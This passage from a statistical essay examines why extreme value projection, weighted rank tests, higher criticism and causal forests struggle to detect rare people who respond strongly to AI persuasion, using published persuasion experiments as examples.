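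Extreme value theory has methods for quantities with an upper limit, and these can estimate the limit when it is unknown. Here the researchers already know the limit because they set it when they designed the questionnaire.

Changes in attitude have a natural zero, but they can't exceed 100 points, and the limit is far lower for anyone who starts high. A researcher who wants to extrapolate to rare responses should therefore measure something like money, time or the number of messages sent, without capping it at a low level.

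### Why projection can't find a separate group

Even with an ideal outcome, projection assumes that the most extreme people continue the pattern of the moderately extreme ones. A small group that responds completely differently violates this assumption.

Two populations could give identical amounts, except that in one of them the conversation makes one person in 10,000 give £20,000. A treated arm of 2,000 drawn from that population would contain no such person in 82% of experiments. Its data would then look just like data from the other population and give the same projection, perhaps £890. A better estimator wouldn't help, because the other people's gifts contain no information about the rare strong responder.

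Finding one of these people wouldn't fix the projection either. Adding one gift of £20,000 to the top 100 would raise the Hill estimate from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the projection to around £1,300. The formula would treat the gift as a sign that the whole tail is slightly heavier, so a researcher would learn more by looking at the list of gifts.

This matters for persuasion because the worst cases may well be a separate group. For instance, a person who gives away their savings after talking to a chatbot may be having a psychotic episode, and not just be slightly more generous than the person who gave £500. Projection is useful for estimating how large ordinary responses get, but a reassuring projection isn't evidence that no such group exists.

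### The odds of a human beating AI

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the estimate that a new human persuader would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI also depends on the shape of a tail. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each class of persuaders and calculated how much of it lay above AI's average effect of 13.9 points. The largest share was 0.09%.

On a bell curve, 0.09% of people lie more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Other distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation but more people that far out.

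| Shape of the distribution of persuaders' ability | Share more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100 |
| Similar curve with thicker tails (Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom) | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| Any shape at all | up to 9.3%, or 1 in 11 |

The 1-in-11 case would require a very odd distribution, in which a small group of persuaders are equally excellent and everyone else is equally mediocre. But the thicker-tailed curve is quite ordinary, and a few dozen persuaders per class are far too few to distinguish it from a bell curve.

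The standard deviation is uncertain too. For the 56 elite debaters, the fitted value was zero, meaning no estimated differences in ability among them. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced it with 0.7 points, the value for all classes combined, which they describe as conservative. It is more cautious than zero, but each debater had only about 18 conversations. If ratings varied as much as in the running example, chance alone would move a debater's average by nearly 3 points, so real differences of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect.

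With a standard deviation of 0.7, AI is about eight standard deviations above the average debater. A bell curve puts the chance of a debater that good below one in a quadrillion, while the thicker-tailed curve puts it at about 1 in 14,000. Neither number means much, since nobody has data that far into the tail.

A calculation that doesn't use a curve gives a more modest result. The first two studies included about 275 different human persuaders, and none had an estimated effect above AI's. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 92 such people could beat AI. For the elite debaters alone, the limit is 1 in 19. Both limits assume that each person's estimated effect is correct. But the best individual estimate was 9.9 points, barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7, which suggests that the model pulled individual estimates strongly toward the average.

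None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that AI is more persuasive than nearly all of these humans. Assuming a bell curve affects only the estimate of how rare the exceptions are.

The 0.1% figure also concerns persuaders and not the people they talked to, so it has no bearing on how common strong responders are.

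## Tests designed for effects confined to a few people

If a conversation strongly affects a few people and doesn't affect anyone else, the treated arm should contain a few outcomes that don't fit with the rest. Statisticians have designed tests for this pattern, some of which also estimate how many people responded. These tests can do much better than a comparison of averages, but in studies of a few thousand people they still can't detect a response as rare as one in 10,000.

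### Comparing how widely outcomes vary

A few very large effects should spread out the treated outcomes, so researchers might compare the two arms' variances instead of their means. In the running example, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 400. One person in 10,000 who moves 50 points adds at most 50²/10,000, or 0.25, to that variance.

The variance of 2,000 ratings has a standard error of about 400 × √(2/2,000), or 12.6. The difference in variance between two arms has a standard error of 17.9, which is 72 times what the strong responders add to the variance. Reducing that standard error to 0.25 would require about 10 million people per arm.

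Even 0.25 is optimistic, because it assumes that strong responders start in the middle of the scale. Someone who goes from 30 to 80 would have ended at 40 if she had moved 10 points like everybody else. Both 40 and 80 are 20 points from the treated mean of 60, so her strong response leaves the variance unchanged.

A difference in variance would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that ordinary participants responded by different amounts, or that a ceiling at 100 squeezed the treated ratings together.

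### Giving the highest ranks more weight

Rank tests use only the order of the outcomes. The best-known one, the Wilcoxon rank sum test, ranks everyone from lowest to highest outcome and adds up the ranks of the treated people. Every step up the ranking counts equally, so the test works best when a treatment moves everybody by a similar amount.

In 1988 Conover and Salsburg studied tests for treatments that only some patients respond to, which give the top ranks much more weight. A closely related set of weights, called Stephenson ranks, has a simple interpretation. Researchers take every possible group of, say, three participants and count the groups in which the person with the highest outcome is a treated one. In groups of size s, the person with rank r comes out highest in

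C(r − 1, s − 1)

groups, which is the number of ways to choose the other s − 1 members from the r − 1 people ranked below. For groups of three this is (r − 1)(r − 2)/2.

Here is an invented experiment with eight people, small enough to check by hand.

| Rank | Arm | Change in rating | Groups of three in which this person is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treated | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | Control | −5 | 0 |
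| 3 | Control | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Control | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | Control | +7 | 6 |
| 6 | Treated | +41 | 10 |
| 7 | Treated | +52 | 15 |
| 8 | Treated | +64 | 21 |

The treated ranks add up to 22. Of the 70 ways to split eight people into two arms of four, 12 give a sum of 22 or more, so the Wilcoxon test has a p-value of 17%. The treated person who moved backwards pulls the sum down.

Stephenson ranks give little weight to a treated person with a low outcome. With four of eight people treated, a treated person has the highest outcome in 46 of the 56 possible groups of three. Only 5 of the 70 possible splits give a count that high, and they are the ones that put all three top-ranked people in the treated arm, so the p-value is 7%.

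Stephenson ranks give more weight to the highest outcomes when the groups used to compute them are larger. In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) simulated experiments with 120 people in which the treatment helped some and harmed others. When the average effect was zero or negative, the Wilcoxon test and the comparison of means almost never detected that anyone had benefited, while tests using Stephenson ranks with larger groups often did.

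Caughey and colleagues suggest groups of ten. They report that Conover and Salsburg's results point to five or six when only a small fraction of treated people respond. With very large groups, a few odd outcomes can dominate the result. When the researchers gave one simulated participant an extreme outcome that the treatment hadn't caused, the tests with very large groups lost much of their power.

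### How many strong responders the tests need

These recommendations come from settings where responders are far more common than one in 10,000. In the running example, groups of ten barely help. The table shows roughly how many strong responders the treated arm would need for each test to typically reach significance at the one-sided 5% level. It assumes that researchers rank people by change in rating, that these changes have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and that the conversation moves strong responders by 50 points and affects nobody else.

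| Test | Strong responders needed among 2,000 treated people |
|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 60 |
| Difference in mean change | 26 |
| Stephenson, groups of 10 | 25 |
| Stephenson, groups of 100 | 8 |
| Weights that count only the five highest ranks | 5 |

With 4,000 participants, even the top-ranked person belongs to only one in 400 of the possible groups of ten, so a handful of strong responders can't change the count much. Groups of 100 suit an experiment of this size better, though they also make the test more sensitive to a few careless answers.

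With equal arms, a test needs at least five strong responders to reach significance at the 5% level. Even if the treatment has no effect, random assignment puts the person with the largest change in the treated arm half the time, so a single strong responder is no evidence of an effect, however large the change. The top two both land there a quarter of the time. The chance first falls below 5% with the top five, at 1 in 32, or about 3%.

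If one person in 10,000 is a strong responder, researchers would have to treat about 67,000 people to have an 80% chance of including five, and they would need as many controls. That is about four times the 16,100 people they would need to treat if they could recognize a strong responder on sight.

### From a test to a count of people

A significant result shows that the treatment had some effect. In a 2007 paper that also used Stephenson ranks, Rosenbaum went further and constructed confidence intervals for uncommon but dramatic responses.

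Researchers usually turn such a test into a confidence interval by picking an effect size c, subtracting it from every treated person's outcome, and running the test again. If the treated people still rank significantly higher than the controls, an effect of c is too small to explain the data. In the eight-person example, the three top-ranked people rank above every control until researchers subtract 34 points, which brings the lowest of the three level with the best control. Subtracting more raises the p-value from 7% to 13%, so the effect is at least 34 points with 90% confidence.

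The traditional interpretation of the 34 points assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, which makes little sense when only a few people respond. Caughey and colleagues proved that this assumption is unnecessary. For these rank tests and several others, rejecting "everyone's effect is c" also rejects every possibility in which nobody's effect is greater than c. The 34 points are therefore a lower limit on the largest individual effect.

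They then extended the method to count the people with large effects. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most m people have an effect above c. Researchers take the m treated people with the highest outcomes and assume that their effects were unlimited. These people could then have had the lowest outcomes without the treatment, so researchers move them to the bottom of the ranking. They subtract c from the outcome of every other treated person. If the treated arm still ranks significantly higher than expected by chance, they reject the hypothesis and conclude that more than m people had an effect above c. They repeat the test with larger values of m until it no longer rejects the hypothesis.

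Moving the top m people to the bottom is the worst case, since no other choice of m people would leave weaker evidence. The result therefore holds whatever the individual effects look like. It doesn't require a normal distribution or a minimum sample size. The limits hold for all thresholds at once, so researchers can check several without correcting for multiple comparisons.

This caution makes the test less sensitive, as the small example shows. To test whether more than one person responded at all, we set c to zero and move the person with the 64-point rise to the bottom of the ranking. A treated person now ranks highest in 36 groups, and 19 of the 70 splits (27%) give a count at least that high. The data show that one person responded, but not that a second did, even though two others rose by 41 and 52 points.

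Caughey and colleagues applied the method to a study of shoe workers exposed to benzene. They matched 20 workers with 20 unexposed people of similar age, drinking and smoking habits, and compared the percentage of each person's cells with chromosome gaps. With 90% confidence, the largest effect was at least 14.2 percentage points. Benzene exposure would raise the percentage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by more than 5 points in at least 9 of them. Exposure was not randomly assigned, so these figures also depend on the matching having made the two groups comparable.

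These limits can be far below the true values. In one of their simulations, 114 of 120 people gained 2 points each and the other six lost 50 each, which made the average effect negative. The method correctly showed that many people had benefited, but its lower limit on their number averaged only 36.

In a persuasion experiment with a scale from 0 to 100, the method would almost never confirm effects of 50 points. Researchers subtract 50 points from every treated person's change, and strong responders must still outrank the controls after that. Among 2,000 controls, the largest rise would be about 43 points by chance alone, so at least five treated people would have to rise by about 93 points.

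### Getting more from the same data

The original method's worst case is more pessimistic than necessary because it puts everyone with a large effect in the treated arm, although random assignment would normally put some in the control arm. Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, drop this assumption in two ways. One method calculates limits for the treated people and the controls separately, then combines them. The other calculates how many of the people with large effects could plausibly have landed in the treated arm, and makes a small allowance for the chance that more did.

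They tested both on an experiment with 233 fourth-grade teachers, 164 of whom took courses on how to teach electric circuits. The outcome was how much the teachers improved on a test. With 90% confidence, the original method showed that the courses benefited at least 37.8% of the teachers. The new methods raised this lower bound to 52.4% and 46.4%.

Chen and Li also extended the limits from the participants to a larger population, provided that the participants are a random sample of it. The limits become less informative as the population grows.

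A remaining problem is that researchers have to choose the group size before they see the data, because trying several sizes and reporting the best result would produce too many false findings. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* that this choice can greatly change the result. In the teacher experiment, the lower limit was 34% with groups of two, 52% with groups of six, 50% with groups of ten and only 21% with groups of 30.

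The combined test puts the four statistics on a common scale, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value that random assignment would produce. It gave a limit of 50% without anyone having to guess the right group size.

The organizers randomized teachers separately at each of seven sites, but the analysis behind the claim that half the teachers benefited treats all 233 as if they had been randomized together. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the separate randomizations, two versions of the combined test gave limits of 31% and 34%, which are still higher than the 23% to 28% from single statistics.

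Du and Li derive limits of this kind from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two arms' cumulative distributions. They prove that, as the sample grows, their limits at any fixed percentile of the individual effects, such as the median or the 90th, are at least as tight as the best possible bounds.

This result is strong for common responses but doesn't extend to very rare ones. The limits include an allowance for sampling error, which is 3.9 percentage points with 2,000 people per arm and 95% confidence. Because of this allowance, the calculation of the lower limit leaves out the highest 3.9% of treated outcomes, or nearly 80 people's. Raising the 70 highest outcomes by any amount would therefore not change the limit. Shrinking the allowance to 0.01 percentage points, or one person in 10,000, would take about 300 million people per arm.

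### Why a handful of strong responders always remains possible

In the benzene study, the interval for the number of people affected runs from 15 to all 40. The upper limit is always the total number of people, because the test can only reject the claim that few people had large effects.

Researchers can also get an upper limit on the number of strong responders by reversing the signs of the outcomes. The method then gives a minimum number of people whose effect was below 50 points, and everyone else might be a strong responder. Because of the partial identification problem described earlier, this upper limit would be 32% in the running example even with unlimited data. With 2,000 people per arm, Du and Li's method would put it at about 36% of the treated people, or roughly 710.

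These methods can prove that a system strongly affected some people, but a developer making a safety claim can't use them to show that it affected almost nobody. To show that, researchers need an outcome that hardly anyone reaches without persuasion.

### The weakest signal any test could detect

There is a theoretical limit to how well even a cleverer test can find rare strong responders in a small sample. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, study a simplified problem in which most measurements are noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a small share come from the same curve shifted upward. They ask whether a test can tell that the shifted share is there at all.

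The answer depends on how rare the shifted measurements are compared with the size of the sample. Write n for the number of measurements, and express the share as n^(−β) and the shift as √(2r ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger β means a rarer signal and a larger r a stronger one. The detection boundary, which Donoho and Jin credit to Ingster, is

r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4

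r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

With a large enough sample, the best test makes almost no errors if r is above the boundary, but no test does better than guessing if r is below it.

For a share of one in 10,000, β is ln(10,000)/ln(n). With n = 100,000 people, β is 0.8, so r is (1 − √0.2)², or about 0.31, and the smallest detectable shift is √(2 × 0.31 × 11.5), or about 2.7 standard deviations. The last column gives this shift in points for the running example, where changes in rating have a standard deviation of 12.6.

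| People who had the conversation | Strong responders expected | Smallest detectable shift (standard deviations) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.3 | 54 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.7 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.1 | 27 |

The first row is at the edge of the range the theory covers, where β reaches 1. In smaller samples the expected number of strong responders is below one, so there may be none for a test to detect.

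If everyone else moves 10 points, a strong responder with a 50-point effect moves 40 points (3.2 standard deviations) further. According to the table, such people can be detected among 100,000 participants but not among 10,000.

In practice, even 100,000 people would often be too few. The boundary holds as samples grow without limit, so a shift slightly above it may still be hard to detect in a finite sample. A test based on the largest change among 100,000 people, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would detect these strong responders a little under 40% of the time.

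### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin show that a statistic called higher criticism reaches the boundary even when researchers don't know in advance how many responders there were or how far they had moved. The boundary would be of little practical use if reaching it required that knowledge.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest discrepancy:

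HC = the largest value, over levels α, of √n × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

In a persuasion study, each significance level corresponds to a cutoff for the change in rating. Researchers count how many people exceed the cutoff, subtract the number that noise would produce, and divide by the typical chance variation in that number.

The best cutoff for detecting strong responders is often higher than their average change. Suppose 100,000 people include ten strong responders who move 40 points further than the rest. Noise alone would put about 78 people more than 40 points above the average change, and about five of the ten responders would also exceed that cutoff. Five extra people are too few to detect against 78. At 60 points above the average, noise would produce only 0.1 people on average and the responders 0.6. Most responders fall short of this higher cutoff, but anyone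 who passes it is much more likely to be a responder than someone who passes the 40-point cutoff.

For very rare signals, higher criticism has no advantage over looking at the largest value. If one person in 10,000 is a strong responder, it does better only in samples of more than about 215,000 people. With a million people, it lowers the smallest detectable shift only from 2.2 to 2.1 standard deviations.

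### What survey noise does to these figures

The boundary assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that researchers know its exact shape. Survey answers don't meet these assumptions. If one participant in 10,000 misread the scale and appeared to rise by 80 points, there would be ten such people among 100,000, while the bell curve would predict almost no changes that large. Higher criticism would then indicate an effect, even though the conversation had persuaded none of the ten.

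Ordinary differences between people can also make the test's result misleading. Suppose the average effect is 10 points but individual effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. The number of people more than 40 points above the average change would then rise from 78 to about 164, even with no strong responders. The test would correctly reject the bell curve for pure noise, but because of this ordinary variation rather than a small, unusual group.

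Researchers could estimate the distribution of the noise from the control arm instead of assuming its shape. But they would then need the sample sizes required to compare against a background rate, such as 1.3 million people per arm for a rate of 0.1%. The control arm also can't show how much ordinary effects vary, since nobody in it had the persuasive conversation.

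## Searching for susceptible groups with causal forests

The tests for rare effects use only the outcomes. But most persuasion studies also ask participants about their age, education, politics and other traits before the conversation. If strong responders share some of these traits, researchers can look for the group they belong to.

Researchers can estimate the average effect within a group even though they can't observe individual effects. If that average is 50 points or more, some members must be strong responders.

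### Average effects within groups

For people with a given set of traits, written x, the conditional average treatment effect is

τ(x) = average of (rating with the conversation − rating without it) among people with traits x.

If x means "women in their sixties without a degree", researchers estimate τ(x) by comparing treated and control women who fit that description.

Finding susceptible groups gets difficult when there are many traits. Ten yes-or-no traits create 1,024 combinations, so the 4,000 people in the running example would average about four per combination, or two in each arm. Testing one trait at a time avoids tiny groups but can produce false findings. If the effect is the same for everyone and researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant.

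Clinical trials deal with this by naming the subgroups in advance. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, object that this makes it hard to discover strong but unexpected differences. They developed the causal forest to search for such differences automatically and still give valid confidence intervals.

### How a causal forest works

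A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits people into smaller groups by traits such as whether they are over 50 and whether they trust AI.

To grow one tree in the running example, the algorithm might draw 2,000 of the 4,000 participants at random and divide them into two halves of 1,000. One half determines which questions the tree asks. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting these people in two, estimates the average effect on each side, and gives each split a score:

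share of people on one side × share on the other side × (difference between the two effects)².

If the effect is 12 points for the younger half and 8 for the older half, splitting by age scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 4², or 4. If it is 11 points for men and 9 for women, splitting by gender scores 1. The algorithm would choose age, then look for the best split among the younger people and among the older people, and continue until the groups are small. These final groups are called leaves. The algorithm considers a random selection of traits at each split, so that different trees divide people differently.

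The tree's splits then sort the other 1,000 people into its leaves. The estimated effect in a leaf is the mean rating of its treated members minus the mean rating of its controls, calculated only from this second half of the data.

Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it separates the data in this way. Without the separation, the algorithm might create a leaf because a few treated people in it happened to give high ratings, and then use those same ratings to estimate a large effect. The forest still uses every participant's data, because the algorithm draws new halves for each tree.

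The algorithm repeats this a few thousand times. To estimate the effect for a 65-year-old woman who trusts AI, it finds her leaf in every tree and averages the estimates. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) instead counts how often each participant shares a leaf with her and uses these counts as weights in a single comparison of treated people and controls. This gives the most weight to participants who resemble her in the ways that seem to matter for persuasion.

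The confidence interval comes from comparing, for each participant, the trees that include them with the trees that don't. If the estimate for the 65-year-old woman changes a lot when one participant is included, it would probably also change with a different sample. The method adds up this sensitivity over all participants to get a standard error.

These intervals become accurate as the sample grows, if effects change gradually from one set of traits to the next. They also apply to only one set of traits at a time. If researchers report the interval for the highest of the 4,000 estimates, they are again selecting an extreme result.

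### Checking whether the forest found anything

A causal forest estimates different effects for different people even if the true effect is the same for everyone, because the data are noisy. Researchers never see anyone's individual effect, so they can't check each estimate, but they can check whether people with high estimates respond more on average than people with low ones.

*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) demonstrates the method on simulated data for 10,391 students in 76 schools. The data imitate a US experiment that taught students that intelligence can be developed. Athey and Wager estimated each student's treatment effect using only trees grown without data from that student's school.

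They split the students at the median estimated effect and compared the two halves. The average effect was 0.053 larger in the half with higher estimates, on an achievement scale where the overall effect was about 0.25. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.018 to 0.124, so it could have been chance.

They also ran a calibration test, which measures how much of the predicted difference between people appears in the data. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means they are useless. The slope was 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31, so this test didn't find significant variation either.

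But a comparison planned in advance showed that the effect differed between schools where the belief that intelligence is fixed was more common and schools where it was less common (p = 0.003). Athey and Wager warn that a general search can miss a difference that a focused test would find.

Causal forests can also easily give misleading evidence that effects vary. In an analysis that didn't account for which school each student attended, the calibration test appeared to show clear variation, but the evidence disappeared when the forest made predictions for schools it hadn't seen. Persuasion studies face the same risk when people take part more than once, as in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. All of one person's conversations should go into the same part of the data, or the forest may learn to recognize individuals.

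*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes a family of measures, called RATE, for testing a ranking of people. Researchers take participants who weren't used to build the forest and rank them from most to least susceptible. They calculate how much the average effect among the top 1%, the top 2%, and so on exceeds the average for everyone. If the top 10% have an average effect of 16 points and the whole sample has 10, the excess at 10% is 6 points.

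RATE combines these excesses into one number. One version, AUTOC, averages them equally, while another, the Qini coefficient, gives less weight to the very top of the ranking. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, AUTOC was better when 10% of people or fewer responded, and Qini was better when most people did.

The method works for any ranking, so researchers can also test whether a forest does better than a simple rule, such as ranking people by how much they trust AI. A result near zero may mean that the effect doesn't vary, or that the ranking is unrelated to how it varies.

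### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

Every search for susceptible groups depends on comparing effects, which takes far more data than estimating one effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman estimated how much more in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and explained the estimate again in a 2023 post. An interaction is a difference between effects, such as the effect on men minus the effect on women.

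Gelman assumes that half the sample are men and half are women. With N participants in equal arms and a standard deviation of σ, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The effect on men is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large, and the same is true for women. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, and taking the difference multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

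He also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. With half the signal and twice the noise, a study needs 16 (4²) times as many people to detect the interaction with the same power. A study with 80% power for the average effect would have about 11% power for this interaction.

The multiple depends on how large the interaction is. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a 100-person study and a follow-up that tests whether the effect shrinks under a different condition. If the effect shrinks by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 people.

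The rule in Baranger's *Interaction analyses* (2019) agrees with Gelman's, although the two look different because Baranger measures both effects as correlations. In Baranger's rule, an interaction half the size of the main effect needs four times the sample, and one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. A difference between men and women that is half the average effect in points is a quarter of its size as a correlation, so both rules give 16 times the sample.

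In the running example, about 63 people per arm would give 80% power to detect an average effect of 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference in effect between men and women with the same power takes 16 times as many, or about 1,000 per arm. The study has 2,000 per arm, so it would very probably detect such a difference.

Smaller groups are harder to detect. If a group makes up a share q of the sample, the difference between its effect and everyone else's has a standard error 1/√(q(1 − q)) times the standard error of the average effect. The table applies this formula to the running example, for a group that researchers named in advance. The last column is for researchers who adjust for earlier attitudes that have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome.

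| Share of people in the group | Average number among 4,000 | Difference from everyone else that the study has 80% power to detect (points) | After adjusting for earlier attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 400 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 56 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | usually nobody to measure | usually nobody to measure |

Real studies are often much smaller. One experiment by Lin and colleagues included about 300 people who felt strongly about legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts. An AI argued with some of them, and the others served as controls. The AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points toward legalization and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. The 9-point gap between these effects has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it falls just short of significance.

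### A group of one person in 10,000

In the running example, the best case for a causal forest is that all the strong responders share a combination of traits that nobody else has, and that the survey measured every one of those traits.

The sample would still contain no member of the group 67% of the time. Estimating the group's effect also requires members in both arms, and there is only a 3% chance that each arm has at least one. In any one tree, the half of the data used to estimate effects would contain 0.1 members on average. If a member did appear there, her leaf might also include several ordinary people, and her response would be averaged with theirs.

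The forest's splitting criterion also gives little reward for isolating the group. If everyone else moves 10 points, separating the strong responders would score only 0.16 (0.0001 × 0.9999 × 40²), even with perfect information. Separating men from women would score 1 if their effects differed by just 2 points. When the forest chooses splits using data from 1,000 people, noise alone adds an average of 1.6 to the score of any split.

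Athey and colleagues' theory also requires every split to leave a minimum share of people on each side. If that share were 5%, the first split would have to leave at least 50 of the 1,000 people on each side, and the tree could reach a smaller group only through further splits.

Causal forests can underestimate the largest effects even when strong responders are common. Wager and Athey simulated 10,000 people whose effects rose steeply when two traits were both high. Nearly a quarter of them had more than half the maximum effect, yet the forest underestimated the largest effects because it averaged those people with others who responded less. When the data contained only those two traits, 94% of the 95% confidence intervals included the true effect. With six irrelevant traits added, only 73% did. The forest was still far more accurate than matching people to their nearest neighbors.

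A ranking measure wouldn't reveal the group either. If a ranking places a group with share q perfectly at the top, and its members' effects exceed everyone else's by d points, then

AUTOC = d × q × ln(1/q).

For the strong responders, the AUTOC is 40 × 0.0001 × 9.2, or about 0.04 points. With all 4,000 people as test data, the standard error would be about 0.63 points. If 10% of people instead had effects 10 points larger than the rest, the AUTOC would be 2.3 points, which the study would very probably detect.

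Knowing the group in advance makes the effect much easier to detect. With three members in each arm, the difference between their mean ratings has a standard error of 20 × √(2/3), or about 16 points. A 50-point effect is about three times as large, which gives about 86% power. This calculation takes the standard deviation from the rest of the sample, because six people are too few to estimate it.

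But if researchers recruit at random, they still need 30,000 people per arm to get an average of three group members in each. They need about 40,000 to show that the group responds more than everyone else, and not just that it responds, because the difference to detect is then 40 points instead of 50.

If researchers tested a list of 1,000 possible groups, they would need a much stricter significance threshold to avoid false findings. This would raise the required sample only modestly, to about eight members per arm, or 80,000 people. The estimate assumes that the right group is on the list and that errors are normally distributed. With eight members per arm, a few careless answers could easily produce a false discovery.

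### Causal forests in two election experiments

Lin and colleagues used causal forests in experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between them from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference between people who heard arguments for one candidate and those who heard arguments for the other, so it includes persuasion in both directions. It averaged about 10 points in each country with the standard version of the AI.

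The Canadian forest used the 766 people who talked to this standard version. It included 19 traits, such as age, income, religion, political views, trust in AI and everyday use of AI. The Polish forest used data from two of the four versions of the AI and the same kinds of traits, except ethnicity. In both countries, the researchers trained the forest on part of the data and estimated effects on the rest.

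They ranked the traits by how often the trees split on them, giving different weights to splits at different depths. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, where effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. Age ranked first in Poland, where effects were smaller among older people.

Both findings are plausible, but Lin and colleagues label them exploratory, and the samples are small for this purpose. In Canada, the average effect had a standard error of 1.3 points. Even with all 766 people, the study would have had 80% power only to detect a difference in effect of about 7 points or more between two equal halves. The held-out part was smaller than that. The different results in the two countries could reflect a real difference between Canadians and Poles, or noise in the rankings.

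The forests also provide little evidence about strong responders. If one person in 10,000 is a strong responder, a group of 766 people has a 7% chance of including at least one.

The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* covers an earlier version with only the US experiments. One referee suggested demographic breakdowns to show who was more susceptible. Another asked for an analysis of the people who had switched sides, and wanted the paper to say so if there were few or none. A causal forest addresses the first request, but it can't identify the people whom the AI caused to switch.

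### Why the plots can miss a rare combination

Lin and colleagues plot the estimated effect against one trait at a time, holding every other trait at its median. The plot for trust in AI therefore shows how the estimate changes with trust for a person who is typical on the other traits.

This shows broad patterns clearly but can hide a rare combination of traits. For example, strong responders might be people in the top tenth for age, trust in AI, everyday use of AI and political interest. If these traits are unrelated, one person in 10,000 meets all four criteria.

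The plot for trust would show the forest's estimated effect for a person of median age, AI use and political interest as trust in AI rises from lowest to highest. That person is outside the group at every level of trust. The plots for the other three traits have the same problem, so all four could be flat even if the forest had estimated the group's effect perfectly.

Researchers could instead average over the other traits as they occur in the sample. This would include the group, but only one in 1,000 people with high trust belongs to it, so the group would raise the average at that end of the plot by 0.04 points.

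Searching for rare combinations of traits after seeing the results creates the opposite problem. With nineteen unrelated traits, there are about 62,000 ways to be in the top or bottom tenth on four of them, and more than half of participants would fit at least one. If someone's rating jumped by 50 points because she misread the scale, researchers could probably find a rare combination of traits that seemed to explain it.

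### Subgroups in the comparison of AI and humans

In their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues compared subgroups along 14 characteristics chosen in advance instead of using a causal forest. These characteristics, which included demographic, political and psychological ones, divided participants into 49 overlapping groups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, with a lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points.

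This doesn't mean that the other four groups were different, because AI's lead can be the same size in a small group and still not reach significance. Data Colada warns against treating one significant and one nonsignificant result as evidence of a difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested directly whether AI's lead changed with each characteristic, and corrected for the 14 tests. Two characteristics remained significant, initial attitude (as described earlier) and knowledge of the issue. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

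These tests measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, which is different from susceptibility to AI. Suppose AI moves one group 20 points and humans move it 14, while AI moves another group 10 points and humans move it 4. AI leads by 6 points in both groups, but its effect is twice as large in the first. A similar lead across groups is good evidence that AI's advantage is widespread, but it doesn't show that AI can persuade everyone equally easily. Each group could also still include a few strong responders who can't be identified from its average.

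### When the cause isn't in the data

Suppose a much larger study finds the same average effect for every combination of traits it measured. We could reasonably conclude that these traits don't predict who is easier to persuade, but strong responders could still exist.

For example, people might respond strongly only if they have just had bad news and then hear an argument that reminds them of it. If the survey doesn't ask about bad news, and bad news is equally common in every group, the strong responders will be spread evenly across ages, incomes and levels of trust in AI. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would raise each group's average effect by 0.004 points, so the forest would estimate the same effect for every group even with unlimited data.

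Asking more questions before the conversation, about mood, sleep or loneliness, would help if researchers could guess what makes some people respond strongly. They can't use what happens during the conversation in the same way, because the controls talk about something else. For example, if treated people who mention a dead parent respond strongly, researchers don't know which controls would have mentioned one in a persuasive conversation.

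Finding variation doesn't establish that there are strong responders either, since average effects can differ between groups without anyone moving 50 points. Yadlowsky and colleagues recommend other tests for researchers who want to know whether effects vary at all, even if no trait predicts the variation. But for rare responses, those tests face the sample-size and measurement problems described earlier.

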